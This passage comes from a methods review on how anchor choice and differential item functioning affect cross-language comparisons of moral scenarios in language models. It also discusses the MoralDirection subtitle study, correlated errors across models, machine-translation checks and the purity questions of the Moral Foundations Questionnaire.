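Adding the same number to μ and to every δⱼ leaves this expression unchanged. So if the models are 0.8 logits worse at mathematics in Swahili and every question is sound, we would see the same pattern of answers as if the models were equally good in both languages and every question had become 0.8 logits harder. As in the original ten-scenario example, more data would not distinguish the two cases.

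The same is true of projections. In the notation of the ten-scenario example, a scenario's score in language B is α + βθᵢ + dᵢ, leaving out noise. For any numbers c and k,

α + βθᵢ + dᵢ = (α + c) + (β + k)θᵢ + (dᵢ − c − kθᵢ)

A researcher can attribute a shift shared by all scenarios either to the language or to the scenarios. The same is true of any part of the shifts that grows in proportion to a scenario's goodness. Fixing the scale therefore means setting two numbers, an offset and a slope, which takes at least two anchor scenarios with different English scores. A third anchor provides a first check of whether the anchors lie on a single line.

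Some comparisons don't need anchors. Once the slope β is determined, subtracting one scenario's equation from another's removes α and leaves the difference between their shifts, dᵢ − dⱼ. This difference shows whether the two scenarios shifted by different amounts but, as Wallin and Huang point out, not which of them shifted.

Their example shows how a bad anchor distorts the estimates. Five items have shifts of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst uses the fifth as the only anchor, its shift becomes zero by definition, and the estimated shifts of the others become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.2. The three items with no shift now appear to have the largest shifts, and the group's average ability appears to be 0.8 higher than it is. These estimates fit the data exactly as well as the original values do.

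### When six of the ten scenarios shift

The same thing can happen without an obviously bad choice of anchor. Suppose two translators split the ten scenarios. The first translated scenarios 1 to 4 (pulling a child out of a river, beating a dog, mocking a disabled classmate and sharing a prize) well. The second translated scenarios 5 to 10, which include jumping a queue and all the loyalty, authority and purity scenarios, in a cold, disapproving style that lowered each of their projections by 0.5.

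The six scores in language B are now −0.80, 0.00, −0.48, −0.16, −0.64 and −0.32. The table shows what a researcher would conclude under three rules for placing the line. All three give a slope of 0.8.

| Rule | What it assumes | Intercept α | Shift of scenarios 1–4 | Shift of scenarios 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the line through scenarios 1 and 2 | These two are sound | 0.1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Least squares | The shifts average zero | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
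| Smallest sum of absolute shifts | Most scenarios are sound | −0.4 | +0.5 | 0 |

The first row shows the true situation. In the last row, the researcher flags the four scenarios that did not move and accepts the six that did, because the six are the majority. The researcher would then report that language B makes beating a dog and mocking a disabled classmate seem less bad than they should, when the actual problem is the second translator's style.

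Choosing one anchor from each translator is no better. A line through scenarios 4 and 5 has a slope of 1.22, and beating a dog then appears to score 0.67 too high. The rule that Dhar and colleagues used, which picks the items with the steadiest ranks, would not solve the problem either. Scenarios 1, 4, 6, 8 and 10 keep their ranks exactly, but 6, 8 and 10 are among those that shifted. With the slope held at 0.8, these five anchors give an intercept of −0.2, and all ten scenarios seem to function differently.

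### Ways to fix the scale

The most direct solution is to choose *fixed anchors* before looking at the scores, based on other evidence that they are sound. For moral scenarios, that evidence could be several independent translations, or similar ratings from human readers in both languages. Wallin and Huang describe a trade-off in how many anchors to use. With few anchors, noise in each one strongly affects the line, but adding more raises the chance of including a faulty scenario.

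*Purification* repeats the delta plot's remove-and-redraw remedy until the list of dropped items stops changing. It relies on the first line being roughly right. In the example with two translators, the least-squares line is closer to the faulty scenarios than to the sound ones. If the researcher drops everything more than 0.25 from the line, scenarios 1 to 4 go first. The remaining six fit perfectly, so the procedure stops with the wrong answer. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) warns that methods that start by comparing each item with all the others produce many false alarms when the faults don't cancel out. *Anchor Detection Strategy in Moderated Non-Linear Factor Analysis for Differential Item Functioning* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2025) presents a variant that uses separate statistical criteria for flagging items and for accepting anchors, which can leave doubtful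 items on neither list.

*Penalties* of the lasso type estimate all the shifts at once but charge a price for each. For projections, the researcher would minimize

Σ(yᵢ − α − βθᵢ − dᵢ)² + λΣ|dᵢ|

The second term pushes small shifts to exactly zero, and the scenarios with a shift of zero serve as anchors. This assumes that the true shifts are few or small. Here the absolute shifts add up to 3 (six of 0.5) in the correct explanation but only 2 in the wrong one, so a small penalty selects the wrong one. The result can also depend on λ, and Chen and colleagues note that there is no agreed way to choose it. The usual penalized methods also don't provide valid p-values.

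*Robust scaling* treats faulty items as outliers. It keeps them but gives distant points less weight when estimating the relation between the two scales. A simple version sets the intercept to the median of the scores after removing the slope. In the example, the intercept is then −0.4, and the sound scenarios are the outliers.

Strobl and colleagues shift one group's scale relative to the other's and calculate how unequally the apparent faults are distributed among the items at each position. They use the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality. It is zero when every item has the same apparent fault and approaches one when a single item out of many has all of it. Like the other automatic methods, this one picks the wrong position in the example, where the index peaks at 0.6 for an intercept of −0.4. But it has a second peak of 0.4 at the correct intercept of 0.1, with a drop to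 zero between them. Unlike a single list of flags, the two peaks suggest that the scenarios fall into two groups, which might lead a researcher to ask who translated each one.

*Inference without known anchors*, by Chen and colleagues, presents the method with the best statistical grounding of these when the analyst cannot name any anchors in advance. The method first treats an arbitrary item as the anchor, even though that item may be unsuitable. It then adjusts all the estimated shifts together to minimize the sum of their absolute values. If the items are equally sensitive to the trait, this means subtracting the median shift. To get p-values, the analyst simulates the estimation error thousands of times and repeats the adjustment each time, so the p-values account for uncertainty about the scale.

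The method works if more than half of the items are sound and all are equally sensitive. If the most sensitive item is twice as sensitive as the least, it is enough for more than two-thirds to be sound. Fewer can be enough when the faults go in both directions. In one set of simulations with 500 respondents, 14 of 25 items had small faults, some positive and some negative. Chen and colleagues' method ranked a faulty item above a sound one about 94% of the time, compared with 80% for a lasso and 93% for a conventional test that used ten items known to be sound. The false discovery rate stayed below 5%. These simulations used yes/no answers and several times as many respondents as Dhar and colleagues had, so the method's performance on projections from a hundred models is unknown.

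All the automatic methods depend on an assumption about the pattern of faults, and that assumption may be wrong for moral scenarios. If the anchors are sound, the flagged questions make up about 47% of all 250 in the Swahili mathematics test and about 52% of those in the Swahili knowledge test. In *Measurement bias in caregiver‐report of early childhood behavior problems across demographic factors*, a study of human respondents, every item in a questionnaire about young children functioned differently across characteristics of the caregivers who answered it. Wallin and Huang list widespread faults in mostly one direction as an unsolved problem.

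Which questions are flagged can depend as much on the method as on the data. *Differential item functioning between English, German, and Spanish PROMIS® physical function* reports 272 analyses of the same human answers to 35 questions about physical abilities. The number of flagged questions ranged from zero to all 35. Most analyses flagged few, and those that flagged more than ten all used the same family of tests. It would be sensible to run several methods on moral scenarios too, and to report which flags depend on the method.

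### Choosing anchors with the same data

Dhar and colleagues used the same answers to choose their anchors and to run their tests. The anchors are stable by construction, because the rule would have selected the steadiest quarter of the questions even if every question had been faulty. The rule also exempts that quarter from testing.

Splitting the models into two halves would help in the same way as splitting the paraphrases, but it wouldn't reveal a fault in the text, since both halves would be given the same translation. Another option is to choose the anchors for Swahili using only the other languages. A question whose rank is steady in those languages could still be mistranslated in Swahili, but at least its Swahili scores wouldn't have affected its selection.

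### Models as test-takers

The usual standard errors treat the test-takers as independent. If n test-takers have errors that all correlate at ρ, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.1, 102 models would be worth about nine, and the true standard error of an average would be more than three times the usual estimate. The formula applies to repeated answers too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that on one benchmark ten ratings of the same item by one model were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

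Different models can also make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) studied nine models from seven families that judged how sentences relate to each other, and their errors overlapped so much that the nine models amounted to about two independent judges. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests that counting each family of models once may not be enough to correct for this. Small models in that study estimated unknown quantities, and the average errors of two models on the same questions correlated at 0.83, or at 0.60 to 0.69 by measures less affected by extreme values. The errors of models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than those of models from different families.

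These correlations partly reflect questions that are hard for every model, which item response theory already accounts for. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, analysed 72 models' answers to 14,042 questions and found that most of the excess agreement between models disappeared once they estimated a difficulty for each question. But when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost independent, and their apparent correlation rose as more varied models joined the sample. This is because a mistake that all the models in a uniform group share looks like a hard question.

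The same could happen with a moral scenario. If every model misreads one Swahili word, the scenario will shift consistently, and adding similar models will only make the flag more significant. The flag would be correct for those models but might not hold for others. Dhar and colleagues checked for redundancy among related languages, and agreement on difficulty rose slightly when they removed the Indo-European ones. They report no such check for related models. But each model took the test in every language, so some of its errors may cancel in a comparison between two languages. It isn't obvious whether the standard errors are too small or too large. Resampling whole models, each with its answers in all languages, would account for the pairing. Repeating the analysis with more varied models would help show how much the flags depend on the sample.

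### No answer key

A mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, so if a question is flagged in Swahili, someone can solve the Swahili version and check whether the official answer is still correct. A moral scenario about contradicting one's father in public can't be checked this way, because a shift between languages may reflect a real difference in values.

The lack of a key also affects the choice of anchors. Scenarios such as pulling a child out of a river seem natural choices because people nearly everywhere approve of the act, but if all the anchors are about care, any general difference between care and the other foundations will count as differential functioning in loyalty, authority and purity. With purity scenarios as anchors, the same difference would appear as a problem with care. In the example with two translators, anchoring on scenarios 1 to 4 flags every authority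 and purity scenario, whereas anchoring on scenarios 5 to 10 flags every care scenario.

One precaution is to repeat the analysis with anchors from each foundation in turn. If a scenario is out of line even with others from its own foundation, a general difference between foundations can't explain it. In the two-translator example, this happens only in fairness, where sharing a prize and jumping a queue have moved 0.5 apart. Once the slope is settled, a researcher can say without choosing anchors that the care scenarios have moved up 0.5 relative to the authority and purity scenarios. Deciding which group moved would require outside evidence, such as a second translation of all ten scenarios.

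## Misread words in a moral direction across five languages

In *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022) scored German–English and Czech–English pairs of film subtitles on a moral direction, then read the pairs whose scores differed most to find out why. Very large gaps seemed to come more from errors in the models than from cultural differences.

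The study came out in final form in 2023 and is now dated. Its models have 110 to 125 million parameters, while the Llama model that Kozlowski and colleagues used has 8 billion. It still seems to be the closest anyone has come to checking single texts on a moral direction in several languages.

### How MoralDirection works

Hämmerl and colleagues used the MoralDirection method from *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, which first applied it to BERT, an English model. The method starts from a list of verbs with good, neutral and bad associations, such as "help", "love", "lie" and "steal". Each verb goes into ten templates to form questions such as "Should I lie?". A sentence-embedding model, a language model with extra training to represent a whole sentence as one vector, then encodes each question. The average of the ten vectors is the vector for that verb.

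The questions differ only in the verb, so the vectors should vary mainly in what the verbs mean. The first principal component of the verb vectors becomes the moral direction **m**. Any other phrase with vector **u** then gets the score

score = (**u** · **m**) / s

where s is the largest absolute value among the reference phrases. This puts the reference phrases between −1 and 1. In the original study, "kill people" had the most extreme value and so scored exactly −1. A new sentence can fall slightly outside the range.

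Selecting the verbs has much the same effect as labelling them would. The first component covered 25.6% of the variation with the selected verbs, compared with an average of 14.7% with randomly chosen ones. With the selected verbs, its scores had correlations of 0.78 with the answers of 29 students and 0.79 with those of 234 people recruited online. With random verbs, they correlated at most moderately with human ratings.

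Correlations like these allow large errors on individual phrases. "Eating meat" scored −0.6, although the students' average was 0.0 and the online group's was 0.8. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7, the same as the students' average, but the online group's was 0.0. The second score is an error only if the researcher compares it with the online group's ratings.

### From one language to five

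Hämmerl and colleagues extended the method to Arabic, Czech, German and Mandarin Chinese by machine-translating the verbs and questions. They compared XLM-R, a multilingual model, with five monolingual models. Averaging the activations over all tokens, without sentence training, worked badly, and XLM-R's correlations with the human ratings ranged from −0.30 in English to 0.10 in Chinese. So they trained every model further on sentence pairs from translated versions of the same dataset, and the correlations rose sharply.

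| | English | Arabic | Czech | German | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual model | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Single-language models | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

These scores come from the models' internal vectors, but the human ratings are the same in every column. Those ratings come from the original English-language study, which did not collect any specifically from Arabic or Czech speakers. A low correlation could therefore mean that the model represents a language poorly, or that speakers of that language have somewhat different norms.

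The second row of the table shows that the Czech-only model agreed with the ratings better than XLM-R did in Czech, which suggests that the problem was XLM-R's Czech. XLM-R was trained on 4.4 gigabytes of Czech text, compared with 80 for the Czech-only model. In Arabic, XLM-R and the Arabic-only model did about equally well, so Hämmerl and colleagues thought there might be a real difference in attitudes, although XLM-R didn't seem to capture it well.

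### Poison and presents

For single sentences, Hämmerl and colleagues used a public collection of film subtitles. At first, most of the pairs with extreme gaps in moral scores were bad translations or subtitles matched to the wrong line. Across the German–English pairs, the gap in XLM-R's scores correlated at −0.28 with an automatic measure of translation quality. This correlation weakened to −0.10 after they filtered out poor translations. They then inspected the 500 pairs with the largest gaps for each combination of models.

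The table shows eight of the study's examples. The last column, which is not in the study, is the gap between the two languages in the multilingual model minus the same gap in the single-language models.

| Sentence pair | Multilingual, German or Czech | Multilingual, English | Single-language, German or Czech | Single-language, English | Difference between the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pures Gift.* / Pure poison. | 0.65 | −0.69 | −0.61 | −0.71 | 1.24 |
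| *Ich erwürg dich!* / I'll strangle you! | 0.90 | −0.62 | −0.41 | −0.58 | 1.35 |
| *Jste vrah!* / You're a murderer! | 0.38 | −0.77 | −0.97 | −0.99 | 1.13 |
| *Hab jemandem einen Gefallen getan.* / I did someone a favour. | −0.41 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.28 | −1.25 |
| *Sie brennen darauf, dich kennenzulernen.* / They're dying to meet you. | 0.52 | −0.31 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| *Otrávils nás.* / You poisoned us. | −0.62 | −0.63 | 0.37 | −0.82 | −1.18 |
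| *Verräter wie Sie!* / Traitors like you! | −0.39 | 0.72 | −0.56 | 0.19 | −0.36 |
| *Ich vermisse ihn sehr.* / I really miss him. | −0.41 | −0.26 | 0.69 | 0.23 | −0.61 |

*Gift* is the German word for poison. In XLM-R the German sentence scores 0.65 and the English one −0.69, a gap of 1.34. On their own, these scores could reflect a problem with the translation, a problem with the model or German attitudes to poison. But the German-only model gives the same German sentence −0.61, close to the English-only model's −0.71, so neither the translation nor German attitudes explain the gap. XLM-R also scores the English sentence sensibly, so the fault must lie in how it handles the German, probably because *Gift* looks like the English word "gift".

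A large value in the last column means that the language gap depends on the model, but it doesn't show which score is wrong. To work that out, a reader needs all four scores and has to know what the sentence means. For "They're dying to meet you", the outlier is XLM-R's English score, presumably because of the word "dying". For *Otrávils nás*, it is the Czech-only model's score.

"Traitors like you!" is a harder case. Both models give the German version a negative score and the English version a positive one, so the gap hardly depends on the model. A real difference in values would produce the same pattern, but judging by the wording, it is more likely that the English models treat "like you" as a sign of affection. Rewriting the sentence as "Traitors such as you!" would test this, because it removes the misleading phrase and keeps the meaning.

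XLM-R scores "I really miss him" below zero in both German and English, although missing someone is not a moral failing. Tests for differential functioning detect only errors that differ between conditions. The German and English scores are only 0.15 apart, so no such test between the two languages would flag the sentence.

Hämmerl and colleagues inferred most of their explanations from spelling. They suggested that *vrah*, Czech for murderer, may resemble a transliterated Russian word for a doctor, and that *Gefallen*, a favour, may be confused with the German for "fallen". They had no explanation for why strangling scores so well in German, or why any Czech sentence with a crowbar does. A spelling explanation is easy to test. If *Gift* (poison) scores well because it looks English, replacing it with *Zyankali* (cyanide) should lower the score.

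The examples also don't show how common such errors are, because Hämmerl and colleagues looked only at the most extreme gaps. To estimate a rate, they would have needed to inspect a random sample of pairs. The single-language models are an imperfect control, since their training texts and vocabularies differ from XLM-R's. A positive score for a murderer is hard to explain away, but small gaps in the table mean little.

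### Do newer models still confuse such words?

Words like *Gift* aren't rare. *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026) lists 2,806 words that Dutch and English share with the same meaning and 511 that they share with different meanings, about 15% of the total. Misreading most of the 511 would do no harm in a moral scenario, but a scenario's moral meaning usually depends on one or two words.

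Tanwar, Oke and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing*, tested whether five models, about sixty times the size of XLM-R, could classify an English word and a German word as having the same or different meanings. *Gift* is one of the paper's examples. When the words were spelled the same but had different meanings, four of the models were right in only 2.9% to 8.8% of cases. The fifth, BLOOMZ, labelled nearly all pairs as different, so its results are not very informative.

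A second task gave a milder result. When Tanwar and colleagues named the language and offered two possible meanings, the models did about as well on these words as on others. These tests used single words, whereas a scenario supplies a whole sentence in one language. It seems reasonable to expect fewer such errors in current models but still to check the key words, especially in very short scenarios.

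In March 2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) called it an open question whether moral directions taken from English text work in other languages. In September, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, tested directions taken from Chinese text. They wrote dilemmas about twelve values, including patriotism, integrity and the rule of law, and computed the difference in mean activations between choices that upheld a value and choices that went against it. Adding the resulting vectors to a model's activations made its answers more favourable to these values in all five other languages they tested.

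So the models share at least part of these directions across languages. But Xu and colleagues report averages over many dilemmas, and an average can rise even if the model misreads individual words. Before any intervention, Mistral-7B's agreement with the values was already lower in Chinese (63.6) than in English (88.1), on a scale that appears to run to 100. This gap could come from a shift across all dilemmas in a language, a set of misread dilemmas, or both.

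### Reading in one language and reasoning in another

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used a similar crossed design to study models' answers. They gave nine models dilemmas in English and in Chinese, and instructed them to reason about each version in English or in Chinese. In one dilemma, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model condemned the parents in English and supported them in Chinese.

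Changing the language of the reasoning shifted verdicts by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the dilemma. To check that their translator had not caused the difference, Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with Google Translate and got a similar ratio.

A projection taken right after the model reads the scenario can't include anything that happens during the written reasoning. A scenario might therefore get a normal projection in Chinese but an unusual verdict, even if both measurements are correct.

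### Statements with "never" in them

Hämmerl and colleagues also scored the statements of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which psychologists have used in many countries, and compared the results with existing human data from Germany, the Czech Republic, the United States and China. They first had to reword some statements because the models handled negation poorly. They changed "It can never be right to kill a human being" to "It can be right to kill a human being" and reversed the sign of the score. They also turned "One of the worst things a person could do is hurt a defenseless animal" into a statement about one of the best things, again reversing the sign.

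Reversing a statement is risky because it can hide a misreading. Suppose a model's score depends on "kill" but not on "never", so that both versions score −0.8. The original statement seems to show approval of killing, while the reversed one, whose score is flipped to +0.8, seems to show firm opposition. The second result looks more sensible, but both come from the same response to "kill". Hämmerl and colleagues also made some of the changes after seeing that the scores had the wrong sign, so those changes were bound to produce part of the improvement.

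Even with these changes, no model's scores matched the human averages or the relative importance people gave the five foundations. Scores differed between languages, sometimes considerably, but differences between the countries didn't explain this. The human data were a weak basis for comparison, since most of the samples came from universities. In the three Western countries, people seemed to differ more within a country than between countries.

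The questionnaire includes two control statements to catch people who aren't paying attention, and these come close to being natural anchor scenarios. "Someone was good at math" should score about zero everywhere, and it did in English, Chinese and Czech. In German it scored moderately high in both models, probably because the translation uses *Leistungen*, a word for achievements that has positive connotations. "It is better to do good than to do bad" should score near the maximum, but its scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive. A scenario that seems like a safe anchor to a human reader may therefore be a poor one for the model.

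Larger models also give different profiles in different languages when they answer the questionnaire directly. Farid and colleagues gave it to their models in six languages, with several versions of each prompt. In Hindi the models' sanctity scores rose relative to the other foundations, and in English loyalty and authority were low relative to care. Foundation averages can't show whether profiles like these come from values or from the wording of a few translated statements.

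### How training on parallel text hides differences

One way to build a multilingual sentence model is to train it on English sentences paired with their translations. The model learns to give both sentences in a pair the vector that an English teacher model gives the English one. Hämmerl and colleagues avoided this method because it changes what they wanted to measure.

The effect on projections follows from a short calculation. Let **h**ₑ and **h**ᵦ be the vectors for a scenario in English and in language B, and let **w** be a common goodness direction of length one. Then

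|**w** · **h**ᵦ − **w** · **h**ₑ| = |**w** · (**h**ᵦ − **h**ₑ)| ≤ ‖**h**ᵦ − **h**ₑ‖

The gap in projection can't be larger than the distance between the two vectors. Training that shrinks this distance therefore lowers the maximum gap along every direction, including the moral one, regardless of what speakers of language B think about the act.

Hämmerl and colleagues looked at an existing version of XLM-R with parallel training. Its moral scores in different languages correlated with each other at 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.78 to 0.95 in their own version. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.81 to 0.85. They conclude that parallel training more or less removes cultural differences from the model.

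That may go too far, because their own results gave little sign that the differences were cultural. Parallel training should also correct misreadings, since it repeatedly pairs *Gift* with "poison". The high correlations don't show how much of the difference that disappeared was error. Either way, a researcher who finds no anomalies in such a model has learned little about values. Mistranslated scenarios should still stand out, because their text means something different.

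### How much moral content survives machine translation

The subtitle study was done before language models could translate well. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate about 50,000 English social media posts into Polish. People had already labelled the posts for the five moral foundations. An automatic review of about 200 posts from each of ten collections found no problems in 94.6%, minor problems in 3.9%, and errors, such as reversed meanings or bad grammar, in 1.5%.

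At that rate, a set of 200 scenarios would contain about three errors and eight minor problems. Short, plain scenarios are probably easier to translate than angry tweets. But Claude Sonnet also reviewed the translations, and it may have missed some of its own mistakes. Even the minor problems could affect a goodness score. In one post the writer asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple, and the Polish version uses a much cruder verb, which makes the same act sound worse.

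Skórski then checked whether a simple classifier could still detect each foundation, measuring the chance that it ranks a post with the foundation above one without it. That chance was slightly lower in Polish than in English, with most drops around 0.01 to 0.02. The drop was largest for authority, at 0.016 on Reddit posts and 0.019 on tweets, compared with 0.001 and 0.011 for sanctity.

Skórski attributes the authority gap to differences in how Polish speakers express authority, but the design gives little support for this. No Polish speaker wrote or labelled the posts, so the Polish data contain the judgments of the English annotators. Translation errors, or an encoder that represents Polish less well, would explain the gap just as easily. Skórski suggests having Polish speakers relabel a sample, which would be the right test.

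The encoder in this study, LaBSE, was trained to give translations similar vectors. The average similarity between a post and its translation was 0.89, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For the reasons above, this average shows that most of the content survived translation, but it is weak evidence of how well any single verb was translated.

### Comparing the model with population surveys

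Only people's own judgments can show that an anomaly reflects their values. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model rated 13 acts from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), ten times in each survey language. Its ratings varied between languages but matched people's ratings best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

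The model rated cheating on taxes, taking bribes and similar offences near the bottom of the scale in almost every language, although people were more lenient. Its ratings of homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex varied much less than people's did and stayed near the range of Western countries. In both cases, the model's ratings differed less between languages than people's did between populations. A scenario can therefore pass every test for differential functioning even when the model's ratings fail to reflect a real difference between populations.

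Political violence showed the reverse pattern. People in nearly all countries rejected it, but the model's ratings varied widely, and many fell near the middle of the scale. Since the populations agree, the variation probably doesn't reflect their values. Vicario and colleagues used the surveys' own translations, which makes a gross translation error less likely. They suggest that the model's answers depend on how it interprets the phrase, including the severity of the violence. That would resemble the *Gift* problem on a larger scale, but they did not test this explanation.

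Vicario and colleagues computed one set of model scores per language, so a survey comparison gives Argentina, Chile and Mexico the same Spanish scores, however much their populations differ. People in some countries may also rate everything lower. A researcher should therefore fit a line to the human ratings as well, and compare the scenario's residual in those ratings with its residual in the model.

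### A checklist for a flagged scenario

The table lists five checks for a scenario with an unusual score in language B, and the result to expect from each check under each of three causes. The expected results apply when only one of the causes is present.

| Check | Translation error | Misread word | Valued difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent speakers compare both texts without seeing the scores | They find a change in meaning or tone | They find none | They find none |
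| Another translator starts again from the original | Gap shrinks | Gap stays if the new version keeps the word | Gap stays |
| Replace the suspect word with a synonym | Gap stays | Gap shrinks | Gap stays |
| Score both texts with single-language models | Gap stays | Gap usually shrinks | Gap stays |
| Speakers of each language rate their own version | Ratings differ | Ratings agree | Ratings differ in the same direction as the model's scores |

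The last three checks pick out a misread word, but they can't distinguish a translation error from a difference in values. People who rate a mistranslated scenario will disagree with people who rate the original, because they are judging a different act. Someone therefore has to compare the texts before anyone collects ratings, and this check also takes the least work.

The fourth check can fail when a model misreads a phrase, as both English models did with "Traitors like you!" Trying a synonym as well would guard against this.

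Some scenarios will fit none of the columns. The translation may be sound and the gap may remain with every synonym and in every model, even though speakers of the two languages rate the act alike. The models might have picked up the difference from their training texts, which don't necessarily represent the people who speak the language today. Without ratings from those speakers, a researcher can't tell this apart from a real difference in values and should leave the cause open.

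## The purity questions of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire

Ratings from people can help explain a flagged scenario, but questions written for people can be faulty too. Perhaps the clearest moral example is in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Crone and Laham, 2023) examined the answers of 8,005 people in four samples and found that the purity score did not work the same way for Christians and people with no religion. Crone and Laham traced the problem to a single question, which served as a proxy for religious identification. This result, like the others below, comes from human respondents, not language models.

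### A question about God

The questionnaire has 30 scored questions, six for each foundation. In the first half, people rate from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong. In the second half, they rate how strongly they agree with a statement. Kelley, Fanslau and Kałowski (2023), in *Amending the Polish Adaptation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-PL)*, reprint the English text. Five of the purity questions are about decency, disgusting acts (two questions), unnatural acts and chastity. For the sixth, people rate the relevance of "whether or not someone acted in a way that God would approve of". Crone and Laham almost certainly mean this question, since no other purity question mentions religion.

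Suppose a Christian and an atheist care equally about purity. Of the six purity questions, the Christian answers 4 to the one about God and the atheist answers 0, while both answer 3 to the other five. Their purity scores are the averages of their answers, 19/6 = 3.17 and 15/6 = 2.50, so the question about God accounts for the whole gap of 0.67. On this scale, a single question can change the average by at most 5/6, or 0.83. That would be a large effect, given that purity scores had a standard deviation of 0.99 in Kelley and colleagues' sample of 472 Polish residents.

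The fault is probably nonuniform, with a small gap between atheists and Christians who care little about purity and a large gap between those who care a lot. Atheists' answers are likely to stay near zero however much they care about decency and chastity, while Christians' answers can rise with those concerns.

The fault can also be written as a missing variable. If θ is a person's concern for purity and r is the strength of their religious belief, the answer to a question is

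X = α + λθ + κr + e

If two groups have the same θ, their average answers to a question will differ by κ times the difference in their average r. The question about God has a large κ and the other five presumably have smaller ones, so the groups will differ more on it. The same can happen with a moral scenario. In the ten-scenario example, wearing muddy shoes in a temple is a desecration to someone who holds the temple sacred, but closer to bad manners to someone who doesn't. The scenario's projection might therefore differ between a devout persona and a secular one more than the projections of the other purity scenarios do.

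Whether the question about God is faulty depends on what purity means. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues (2022) reviewed papers from 1990 to 2019 in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* and found about nine understandings of the term, ranging from respecting God to not eating gross things. If purity means respecting God, the question may be the best one in the scale, and the gap between Christians and atheists is a real difference. They conclude that purity is not a coherent construct. They aren't neutral, because they favour a rival theory that bases moral judgment on perceived harm, but the variety of definitions is a problem for any theory that treats purity as one thing.

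The whole purity foundation may also suit some cultures better than others. Kitamura and Matsuo (2021), in *Development and Validation of the Purity Orientation–Pollution Avoidance Scale*, argue that it assumes Christian beliefs, and they built a separate scale for Japan. If they are right, answers to several purity questions could shift together between Japan and a Christian country, and no single question would stand out.

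### Twenty questions in 27 countries

The problems go beyond purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, by Atari, Haidt and colleagues, reports that Iranians' and Americans' raw scores are not directly comparable because the two populations answer in different patterns. It also cites a test of the questionnaire's 20-question short form on students in 27 countries. Atari, Haidt and colleagues rebuilt the questionnaire in response to these problems.

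That test used factor analysis, which explains correlations between answers with a few underlying variables, called factors. In the formula Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ, the factor is ξ, and the slope λᵢ is the question's *loading* on it. According to Moral Foundations Theory, there should be five factors, and each question should load mainly on the factor for its own foundation.

The researchers divided the countries into three sets of nine, to revise the model on one set and test it on the next. In every country of the first set, the standard model estimated a correlation above 1 between at least one pair of factors, which is impossible. This often happens when a model has more factors than can be distinguished from the answers. The researchers then pooled the nine countries and rotated the factors to match the five foundations as closely as possible. Even then, only 10 of the 20 questions had their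 highest loading on the intended factor. The purity questions about unnatural acts and about disgusting acts that harm nobody loaded highest on the authority factor. The care questions about compassion and about hurting animals loaded highest on the fairness factor.

A revised model, which let some questions load on more than one factor, ran successfully in six countries of the second set but only two of the third. The researchers tested four increasingly strict forms of invariance for the six countries. The comparative fit index in the table should ideally be above 0.95.

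| What the model holds equal across countries | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|
| Which questions load on which factors | 0.870 |
| The loadings as well | 0.819 |
| The intercepts as well | 0.621 |
| The error variances as well | 0.492 |

The fit was already poor in the first row of the table, but it fell most when the intercepts had to be equal, which suggests uniform differential functioning in some questions. The table doesn't show which questions or how many.

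The question about God can't be the cause, because the short form doesn't include it. Removing the best-known faulty question is therefore not enough to make the questionnaire comparable across countries. But the study was a hard test for the model, because it had only 139 to 411 students per country and they all answered the questions in the same order, which may have inflated the correlations between neighbouring questions.

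### Five factors in 30 societies

Doğruyol, Alper and Yılmaz (2019), in *The Five-Factor Model of the Moral Foundations Theory Is Stable*, also used a short form and reached the opposite conclusion. In data from 30 societies, they found the five factors both in Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies and in others. But the questions' loadings differed between the two groups.

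The two studies can both be right, partly because the same five-factor structure can hold in every society even if the questions' loadings differ. Suppose three authority questions have loadings of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in one society and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 in another. The structure is the same because the three questions measure one factor in both societies. But if one person from each society stands two units above the average on authority, their expected answers to the first question rise by 1.4 and 0.6 points respectively. These increases differ by 0.8 points although the two people are equally concerned about authority, so the question functions differently in the two societies.

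That doesn't explain why the standard model failed in all nine countries. Sample size probably contributed, since it is harder to estimate five factors from a few hundred students in one country than from broad groups of societies, where differences between countries partly average out. Researchers also apply different standards of success, and the five-factor model can fit better than the alternatives while still describing the answers badly. According to Atari and colleagues, several studies have found that five factors fit better than one or two, but the fit in all of them was substantially below the conventional thresholds.

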